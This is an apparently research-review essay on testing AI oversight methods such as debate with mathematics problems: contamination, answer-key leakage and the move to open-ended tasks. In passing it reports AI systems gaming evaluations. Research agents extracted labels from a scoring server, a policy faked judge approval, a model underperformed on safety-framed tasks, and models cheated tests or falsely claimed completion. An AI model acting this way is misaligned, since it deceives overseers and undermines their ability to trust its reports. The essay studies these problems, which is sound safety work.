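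Wu and colleagues agree that the limit favours likely tokens, but argue that on MATH-500 these tokens often belong to memorized answers. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. But the arithmetic problems also differ from MATH-500 in being long calculations with decimal answers, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards might have failed for one of those reasons instead.

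Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose when they removed it. A Llama model trained on another model's reasoning also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500, before its training collapsed. The Llama result is poor evidence against contamination, because they note that both the original Llama model and the model that supplied the reasoning show contamination on MATH-500.

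Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most attempts are right. They define damage as the advantage right answers would get from correct rewards minus the advantage they get from random ones. But random rewards give right answers no advantage on average, so the expected damage always equals the full advantage that correct rewards would have given. The theory may explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it does not explain why their accuracy rises.

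Some of the improvement may not involve mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had underreported the models' accuracy before training. Better prompts and settings could have produced much of the gain without any training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better before training when they left out the chat template, the standard formatting for conversations.

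In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated word problems, which cannot have leaked. They took two versions of an OLMo 2 model, from just before and just after the start of a training stage with more task-focused data. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the earlier version, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, while the earlier one started at 2.5% and never ended above 9.5%. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out a skill that the model already has but rarely uses.

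However, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, and picking out the best run requires an answer key. The extra training data may also have included many problems of the same form. Leaked answers therefore don't fully explain the gains from random rewards, but they probably contribute on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open and notes that the gains largely disappear on AIME 2025. That fits the memory explanation, although the AIME problems are also harder.

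### Finding problems that no model has seen

Each remedy for contamination has its own cost and leaves some of the problem unsolved:

| Remedy | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contests held after the training cutoff | Little money, but constant renewal | Few problems, some with close relatives online |
| Private problem sets | Expert writers and reviewers | Outsiders cannot check the results, and testing can leak the problems |
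| Generated problems | Almost nothing per problem | Narrow range of mathematics |
| Altered problems | Careful editing and new answers | Memorized methods still help, or the difficulty changes |

New contests are a cheap source of test problems because the organizers have already written and checked them. Balunovic and colleagues spent about $2,000 on model queries to test over 50 models on 162 problems. But the AIME has only 30 problems a year across its two papers, so each problem is worth over three percentage points of a model's score. Eight of the AIME 2025 problems also had similar versions online before the contest.

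A contest's problems can be in one model's training data but not in another's. *Seirênes* (2026) uses AIME 2025 as a clean test for Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, but not for the Qwen3 models released in August 2025. An oversight experiment needs problems newer than the training data of every model in it, including the debaters and any reward model.

Private sets can be larger and harder, but Humanity's Last Exam needed a prize pool of $500,000 to attract contributions. *Soohak* (2026) describes withholding problems or answers as giving up transparency and reproducibility to keep a benchmark useful for longer. Private problems also don't stay completely secret, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer. Zhang and colleagues held back some GSM1k problems in case this caused a leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five forms of contamination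 and finds that a private test set addresses only one.

Programs can produce unlimited arithmetic problems like those of Wu and colleagues, but a judge that is good at checking long calculations may still miss a gap in a proof. Rewording existing problems seems to help little. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a test of twenty ways to update a benchmark, in which no method that preserved the meaning significantly improved resistance to contamination across all five evaluation sets. Rewording can also make problems harder or easier, so a lower score on the reworded problems does not prove that the model had memorized the originals.

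Researchers would ideally compare a model that may have seen the answers with a clean model, one of similar ability that has not seen them, but such clean models are scarce. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks and found no clean model for nine of the benchmarks, because almost all the models were newer than those benchmarks.

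Problems from a public contest may enter a model's training data in less than a year. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave AIME problems to Claude Sonnet 5 at a low effort setting. The model correctly answered two problems from the February 2025 contest in about ten tokens each, which left no room for hidden reasoning. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. The model's training cutoff was January 2026, 11 months after the first contest and about a month before the second. Two problems are not proof, as Moon acknowledges, but models can rarely solve an AIME problem in ten tokens without having seen it.

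New contests can also become too easy before they leak. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the original MathArena contests became saturated within a year. MathArena now adds new Project Euler problems every week and questions from recent research papers every month. It turns off web search for the research questions because the papers containing the answers are public. When Moon tested Claude Fable 5 on AIME 2026 in July, five months after the contest, the model solved all 30 problems, which left no wrong solutions to test a judge on.

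## How the answer key influences the method under test

Even when no model has seen the problems, the answer key can affect an experiment through the researchers' decisions. Researchers who say they oversee a model without ground truth usually mean that the judge and the training process never receive the correct answers. But the researchers see scores based on the key while they work, and may use them to decide which problems to keep, how to word the prompts or when to stop training. An overseer without a key would not have these scores to guide such decisions.

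### Five uses of the key

Researchers can use the key in five ways, listed here from the weakest influence to the strongest:

1. **Final scoring only.** They fix the method and the problems in advance and use the key only to count errors at the end.
2. **Choice of data set.** They use the key to decide which problems to test on, for example by dropping sets that are too easy.
3. **Choice of prompts and settings.** They try several versions of the method and keep those that score well.
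4. **Choice of checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. They score many checkpoints and report the best.
5. **Training signal.** The key determines the labels or rewards from which the models learn.

One way to place an experiment on this scale is to ask what would change if the researchers had used a different key. If they used the key only for final scoring, the reported accuracy would change, but the method and the problems would not. The later uses also differ in how much information from the key can reach the method. Choosing one of 16 checkpoints conveys at most as much information as the answers to four yes-or-no questions, while training on 10,000 labelled solutions can convey 10,000 such answers.

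| Use of the key | Study | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data set | Elasky and colleagues | They dropped three sets because of wrong labels and four because their models had mastered them. |
| Data set | Jiang and colleagues | They kept only questions that exactly one of the two consultants had answered correctly. |
| Prompts and settings | Wells and colleagues | They revised the prompts partly to make the solver's reward correlate with its accuracy. |
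| Prompts and settings | Canavan and colleagues | They chose the model layer where one label-free method worked best on GSM8K. |
| Checkpoint | Sun and colleagues | They picked checkpoints by accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels of MATH. |
| Checkpoint | Kenton and colleagues (2026) | They used the key to find the peak of each training run and compared the peaks. |
| Training signal | Kirchner and colleagues | They trained the verifier on labels from the key and used the key in the prover's reward. |

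All of these studies used the key for more than final scoring, and some used it in several ways. Kirchner and colleagues, for example, also needed it to decide when to end a round of training. They stopped once the verifier scored the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as high as the helpful prover's right ones, and they needed the key to know which solutions were wrong. They state that they studied the easier case, in which labels are available.

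### Choosing the problems and the prompts

Dropping a data set with a faulty key is sensible, because the errors would hide real differences between protocols. But it biases the results if researchers look for errors only where their method did badly. Elasky and colleagues give label quality and saturation as their reasons for dropping data sets, and neither depends on how well debate performed. Still, removing the sets that their models had mastered limited their conclusions to tasks with room for improvement, and an overseer without a key might not know whether a task has such room.

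Using the method under test to help correct the key is riskier. While running debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues noticed that some automatic tests did not match the task descriptions, and they built a corrected version of the set. They left it out of their main comparison. If they had included it, they would have tested debate on a key that no longer contained the errors debates expose but might still have contained errors another protocol would have exposed.

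A method can perform better simply because researchers worked harder on its prompts. Wells and colleagues admit that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Elasky and colleagues limited their prompt revisions to avoid overfitting, but a simpler prompt for the judge still roughly halved debate's advantage on programming. They treat the smaller figure as the more robust estimate.

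### The best of several noisy scores

Choosing the highest of several scores makes a method look better even if all the candidates are equally good. Suppose a training run produces ten checkpoints, each of which would solve 70% of problems in the long run. A researcher tests each one on a separate random sample of 200 problems. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

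On average, the highest of ten independent scores lies about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best checkpoint appears to solve about 75% of the problems. Its expected score on new problems is 70%.

Suppose that the baseline also solves 70% and the ceiling is 80%. If the researcher tests the baseline only once and gets 70%, the performance gap recovered appears to be (75 − 70) ÷ (80 − 70), or 50%, although the method is no better than the baseline. The error grows with the number of candidates. Five prompts, four random seeds and ten checkpoints make 200 combinations, and the best of 200 such scores would average about 79%.

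In real experiments the effect is usually smaller, because researchers test the checkpoints on the same problems and neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers. Using more problems also reduces the effect. With 2,000 problems per checkpoint instead of 200, the best of the ten scores in the example would average about 71.6%.

A separate validation set removes this inflation. Sun and colleagues chose their checkpoints on one set of 500 problems and reported accuracy on another, so lucky results on the first set did not raise the reported scores. But their policies were supposed to learn to solve hard problems without labels for them. If the validation set had the same mix of levels as MATH, about 270 of its problems came from levels 4 and 5, and the researchers used the answers to these problems to decide when to stop training. This probably helped much less than training on the answers.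 However, reinforcement learning with their reward model raised the number of hard test problems solved by only three, so even a little help could matter.

### Real peaks that an overseer could not find

A checkpoint can also score highest because it really is the best, as when a model first learns the task and then learns its supervisor's mistakes. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, Burns and colleagues measured the gain from using the correct labels to choose when to stop training. On the language tasks, this recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping according to the weak labels. They call using the correct labels this way "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method. With their confidence-based training objective, the advantage over stopping on weak labels shrank to about 5 points when the gap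 between the weak and strong models was large.

Using the answer key to choose checkpoints can favour the baseline more than the new method. Suppose a policy trained without a critic peaks at 73% accuracy, then learns to fool the judge and ends at 60%. With debate, the policy peaks at 75% and ends at 74%. Debate has an advantage of 2 points if we compare the peaks, but 14 if we compare the final models. A developer without the key would probably have missed the baseline's peak, so comparing peaks makes the baseline look better than it would probably be in practice.

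The comparison by Kenton and colleagues has this feature, but the way they selected training steps may also have helped debate. For each run, they searched for the step with the highest accuracy, using a rolling average and allowing for uncertainty, and then measured accuracy on the same validation results. Averaging reduces the influence of luck but doesn't remove it. Accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer under debate, so the search had more chances to pick a step that scored well by luck. This could explain part of the two-point difference between the peaks, but not the baseline's later decline, which is visible without choosing any checkpoint.

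A fairer comparison would use a stopping rule that needs no key. Kenton and colleagues ran contests between solvers and critics from nearby points in training, and the judge alone decided who won. A developer could use such contests to stop training when neither player was still improving, without knowing any correct answers. The baseline has no critic, so it would need a different rule, such as a training length fixed in advance.

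### AI agents that search for a method

The influence of the key grows when AI agents can try hundreds of methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve weak-to-strong generalization. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Each agent could propose ideas, write code and train models, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. They did not have the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them by the performance gap recovered.

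The agents searched mainly on a task in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Giving each agent a different, loosely described starting point helped. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, agents without this guidance soon settled on similar ideas, but still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers.

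Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned the test set into a validation set. In one extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted correct labels from the server. Each example had two possible labels, so an agent could submit each in turn, leave its other predictions unchanged and see which scored higher. The agents did this for the five examples they were least certain about. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

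The researchers also had tasks in which a model judges solutions to mathematics and programming problems, but they kept these out of the main search because the agents had found shortcuts. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to accept it, without using the teacher. On programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Wen and colleagues had also set aside mathematics problems from a different source and harder programming problems for testing, but these did not expose the shortcuts. For example, the most common answer was usually right on the AIME test problems too. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used such shortcuts.

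To see whether the ideas from the chatbot task worked elsewhere, the researchers applied two of them to mathematics and programming. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves:

| Idea | Gap recovered on mathematics | Gap recovered on programming |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the chatbot task | 94% | 47% |
| Second idea | 75% | Below zero |

The best idea still recovered twice as much on programming as the best method tuned by people. The second idea relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on programming than on mathematics. These results are good evidence that the agents had found more than lucky seeds. But because the researchers could adjust the settings for each new task, the figures may be somewhat higher than an overseer without the answer key could achieve.

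The researchers then tried one idea in Anthropic's production training system, using Claude Sonnet 4 and data on which chatbot replies people found helpful. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the student's preference between the replies, and corrects the labels accordingly. Its best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had recovered 78% of the gap on the chatbot task, not 97%. The top method may therefore never have been tested in production.

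Wen and colleagues think the attempt failed because Sonnet 4's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the labels. They measured these preferences only by asking the model to choose A or B in a single token, and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents developed them on. If they are right, the method may be sound but depend on a condition that held in the small experiment and not in production.

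### Fixing the method before the test

A stricter experiment would develop the method on one task and test it once on another. For example, researchers could use the answer key freely while developing a debate protocol on programming problems. Before testing it on mathematics, they would write down the prompts, the word limits, the stopping rule and the measure of success. They would also tune the baseline as much as the debate protocol. Someone else would hold the mathematics key and score each method once, and the researchers would report the results from every random seed. If they changed the protocol after seeing the results, they would need a third task to test it.

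The key for the second task needs checking too, but the people who correct it should not know which protocol a correction would favour. They could settle disputed answers before anyone sees the judges' verdicts.

Elasky and colleagues added mathematics to their earlier work on programs and puzzles. But they wrote new prompts for each setting, so the new results do not show how well the original prompts would have worked on mathematics.

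AI agents need a hidden test as well as a hidden key. In a comment on *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a developer describes giving Claude three sets of images: one it could use freely, one it could use only by submitting solutions for a score, and one that stayed completely hidden. The developer told Claude that the third set would provide the true score, hoping to discourage "lottery-farming", the comment's term for resubmitting until it got lucky.

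In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) added more demanding tests to agents' search for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. The agents optimized for several benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

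Testing a method only once requires many problems, because the researchers cannot repeat the test until the result is clear. A good method may also fail because a setting such as the learning rate does not suit the new task. Researchers with an answer key could fix the setting quickly, but an overseer without one would have the same difficulty, so the failure is relevant to whether the method is ready to use.

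## From mathematics to open-ended and value-laden tasks

Developers mainly want oversight for work that has no answer key, such as research summaries, experimental designs and advice on moral questions. Anyone who concludes from a mathematics experiment that a method will help with such work is relying on several assumptions:

1. Errors can be located. A critic can point to the false step or the missing case that makes a solution wrong.
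2. A located error settles the matter. Once the judge has seen it, the judge can reject the solution.
3. Competent judges agree about what is correct.
4. Evidence does not have to be weighed. Each step either follows or does not, and nobody has to decide how much it counts.
5. The model has no reason to mislead the judge, apart from its reward.

Competition mathematics nearly satisfies all five. The main exception is that when the label depends only on the final answer, a solution with a real flaw can still be labelled correct.

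### Research mathematics without a key

Research mathematics is the nearest case without an answer key. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, as Chen reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

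OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. A spokesperson said the company withdraws only papers it cannot repair.

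So errors in research proofs can be located, but the authors may be able to fix them. A judge who correctly rejects a proof over a repairable error may still be wrong about the theorem. The three withdrawals give only a minimum for the number of faulty manuscripts, since they include only those whose errors came to light within a day.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some code for the proof checker Lean, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog. Even when a Lean proof is complete, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

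Xena illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. The formal version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will never accept a proof of it. A misstatement that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the formal version also required c to be smaller than a, it would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof unrelated to Fermat's theorem.

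Of the 290 theorems in the release that have Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem states only a corollary from the paper.

A Lean expert can usually compare the two statements easily. An exception is the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Running the check can also be difficult. The blog's author needed a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory to compile Anthropic's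 formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long.

Research mathematics still has most of the features that make competition problems convenient. A protocol that helps a judge with olympiad proofs has a good chance of also helping with research proofs, if the judge can follow them.

### A summary, an experiment and a hospital bed

Suppose a model has three other jobs: summarizing 40 trials of a drug for a health agency, designing an experiment to test whether another model is honest, and advising a hospital on which of two patients should get the last intensive-care bed.

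| | Drug summary | Honesty experiment | Hospital bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a critic point to the error? | Yes for false figures, less easily for omissions | Yes, if the critic thinks of looking for it | Only if it is an error of fact |
| Does one error settle the matter? | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Do competent judges agree? | On the figures, less on the emphasis | Often not on what a result would show | No, and none of them need be mistaken |
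| Can the judge avoid weighing evidence? | No | No | No |
| Can the judge assume that the model is not misleading? | Usually | Doubtful | Not if it has learned to please people |

A critic can prove that the summary contains a wrong figure by opening the trial report. Omissions are harder to prove because there is no fixed list of side effects that a summary has to mention. By contrast, the solver who tried to show that n³ + n + 3 is never divisible by 7 had to cover exactly seven remainders, so nobody could dispute that one was missing.

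The experiment may contain an error that no reviewer thinks to look for. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer may not check for it. In a proof, even a strange error is a false or missing step, so a checker who goes through every line may notice it.

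The advice to the hospital may get a patient's chances of survival wrong, and a doctor can correct that error. But the advice could also give too much weight to the patients' ages even if every sentence in it is true.

Many flaws in such work are real but minor. One wrong figure may leave the conclusion about the drug unchanged, and every experiment has a limited sample. A critic rewarded for rejections could therefore attack good work without saying anything false. A judge can dismiss a false objection to a line of algebra by checking the line, but when an objection is true, the judge has to decide how much the flaw matters. Debate should work better on serious flaws. For example, if the file name reveals that the task is a test, the experiment is worthless, however good the rest of the design is.

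Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, and fuzzy if the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people would struggle to define what a bus looks like, but they recognize a picture of one when they see it. The researchers are concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

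On such tasks, agreement among experts doesn't guarantee that the answer key is right. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light waves travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. They gave up this idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Graders using an answer key written by experts in 1880 would have marked the right answer wrong. Physicists could correct the mistake through further experiments, but developers who wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe may not get the chance to correct theirs.

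### People judging claims they cannot easily check

Some experiments have tested oversight on subjects other than mathematics, using questions that the judges knew little about. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics. For one pair, about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the judge had to decide whether the policy restricted an existing market or concerned only exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns, and the judge could see everything they wrote. The judges answered before and after reading the debate, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic.

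Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). In assigned consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. More people switched to the right answer in the debates than chance would easily explain (p = 0.028), but the final accuracy is not impressive, since 92 people who guessed would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

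An overseer without an answer key could make some use of the judges' confidence. Among people who had read a debate, 61% chose the right statement, but this rose to 75% among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

Debate had inconsistent effects on model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think the stronger models had already seen the facts in their training data, which left little for a debate to add. Debate also has little to add on mathematics problems that models already solve almost every time.

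The researchers also set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions that gave some a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When the copies had to reach a consensus after the debate, the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When they were free to disagree, the only copy with the right answer gave it up in 26% of cases, while the only copy with the wrong answer corrected it in 18%. Agreement among judges can therefore come from conformity, and requiring it can make the verdict less accurate.

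All these questions had a definite right answer, although the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no domain experts checked them. Contested factual claims are also either true or false, though people may dispute them for political reasons. Rahman and colleagues studied such claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), comparing judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs. Carro and colleagues report that debate did better than consultancy in that study, but that its human judges started out more accurate and improved less than those in the newer study.

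In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary situation. They told 192 people that a chatbot was right most of the time, and had them question it about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the chatbot. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, so people using it would have done better to accept all its answers.

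Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but the difference in overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% for the others) could be due to chance. Some participants found errors without knowing the subject. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies.

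In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Existing beliefs have more influence on an online search than on a calculation, because the person searching chooses which pages to open and which to believe, while checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 has the same outcome whatever the checker expects.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the first sandwiching experiment, by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a model did better on MMLU than either the people or the model alone. They found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The researchers suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose a person is certain of 25 answers out of 100 and copies a model that is right on 66% of the others. The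 person would get 25 + 0.66 × 75, or about 75 answers right, the same as in the experiment, without evaluating any arguments. This strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Weighing evidence is the part of open-ended work that differs most from mathematics. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over research on AI safety. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). In their example, the agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the model is not scheming. All ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, so if the theory is wrong, the evidence in every paper fails.

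Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose an overseer initially gives a 50% probability to scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, then after reading them:

probability of scheming = 1 ÷ (1 + 2¹⁰) = 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the results would be the same whether or not the model is scheming. Ten favourable results are then 0.9 ÷ 2¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.101 times as likely from a scheming model as from one that is not scheming. This gives:

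probability of scheming = 0.101 ÷ (1 + 0.101) = 9.2%

Ten more papers based on the same theory would lower this only to 9.1%.

A critic could examine each paper in this example without finding a mistake. Debate suits proofs because the debaters can narrow their dispute to one step, and if every step holds, so does the conclusion, so combining the judge's verdicts takes no further judgment. In a safety assessment, however, the answer to each smaller question is a probability, and the right way to combine the probabilities depends on what could make several of them wrong at once. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine them.

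The smaller questions may also be fuzzy. For example, one might be how much can be learned about the next model from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned one. Breaking up the task still helps if such questions are easier to judge than the whole task, but it isn't yet known whether they are.

A critic could object that all ten papers depend on one theory, and the judge could confirm this by reading them. But the judge would also have to estimate how likely the theory is to be wrong. If that chance is 1% instead of 10%, the probability of scheming falls from 9.2% to 1.1%, and the judge may not be able to tell from the papers which figure is right. Other connections are harder to notice. Papers can be dependent as a group even if no two of them seem related. The agents that write the papers may share training data and weights, and the people who review them may share biases.

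Shared errors occur in mathematics too. One sign error invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts, and a majority vote gives the wrong answer when most attempts contain the same mistake. In mathematics, though, a correct answer key or a careful reader can expose the error without anyone having to estimate its probability.

To study fuzzy tasks, Bowkis and colleagues propose tests that still have known answers. Some would use tasks that are easy for an expert to judge and hard for a non-expert, much like Cotra's sandwiching. Others would use research projects completed after the model's training data end, so that the experimenter knows the results but the model does not. Researchers could also have a model forecast related events, which would directly test whether it combines correlated evidence well. Such tests would be a better guide to open-ended work than mathematics, but they would cost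 more, and an expert may share the errors of the field.

### Questions of values

The hospital bed case lacks even these substitutes. Two doctors may agree on every fact, hear every argument and still disagree, and no later event will show which of them was right. An experimenter could survey the public and use the majority opinion as the answer key, but a judge who scored well would then be good at predicting what people think, which is a different skill from giving good advice.

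Researchers can still measure how people or models respond to arguments about values. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro and colleagues, 2025) did this with subjective questions. The group's newer paper cites it as evidence that a judge may favour whichever debater speaks second. An experimenter can test for this without knowing the right answer, because a verdict that changes when the debaters swap places has been influenced by something other than their arguments. But a protocol could pass this test and still lead every judge to accept the same bad advice.

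An experimenter can check some parts of the advice against known answers, such as whether it states the patients' chances of survival correctly and whether it describes both options. A method that improved these parts would be useful, and mathematics experiments may help predict whether a method will do so. They cannot show whether the method leads to better decisions about who gets the bed.

### A model with a reason to mislead

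In most mathematics experiments, the model has no known stake in the outcome except its reward. Kirchner and colleagues had to instruct and train a prover to write deceptive solutions. A model may have a stake in AI safety work, because the results can affect how developers train or restrict it and its successors. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. A model that behaved this way could still do its best on every mathematics problem, and a mathematics experiment would then make its overseer look more reliable than it would be on safety work.

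Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research by AI agents could go badly wrong even without deliberate sabotage. Models already mislead people when they cannot do what was asked. According to developers' figures that the researchers cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Problem sets with an answer key contain few impossible problems, because someone has usually solved each one before it is added. They therefore seldom test whether a judge would notice that a model has hidden its failure, although open-ended research will often include tasks that no one knows how to do.

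### When failure on mathematics counts

Someone could accept all of these objections and still argue that experiments on mathematics problems with known answers can rule out bad methods, even if they can't confirm good ones. A method that fails where errors can be located and competent judges agree seems unlikely to succeed where neither is true.

Rejecting an oversight method because it fails on mathematics problems is often reasonable, but there is at least one counterexample. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, debate helped most judges when a text was hidden from them, but helped little or not at all on the group of tasks that included GSM8K. A developer who had tested only on that group would have rejected a method that works when the judge lacks information. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information, and less when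 it has to change an existing belief.

A method can also fail on mathematics because the judge can already solve the problems, or because the label depends only on the final answer. Neither failure is much evidence of how the method would do on a drug summary, where the judge cannot work out the answer alone and would benefit from knowing about a serious flaw.

Other failures have causes that are likely to recur on other tasks. The policy that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained without a critic learned to add approving remarks that seemed to come from the judge. This trick did not depend on the mathematics, and it might work even better on a research summary, which the judge has fewer ways to check independently. Critics that win by writing at length would probably also be a problem elsewhere.

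Researchers who use mathematics as a filter therefore need to find out why a method failed, for example by reading the transcripts or by repeating the experiment with a weaker judge or a different kind of label. A method that passes the filter may still fail on other tasks. The automated researchers' method did well in a small experiment on judging which chatbot replies people prefer, but produced no clear gain on the same kind of task in Anthropic's production system, and the step from competition problems to a safety assessment is much larger.
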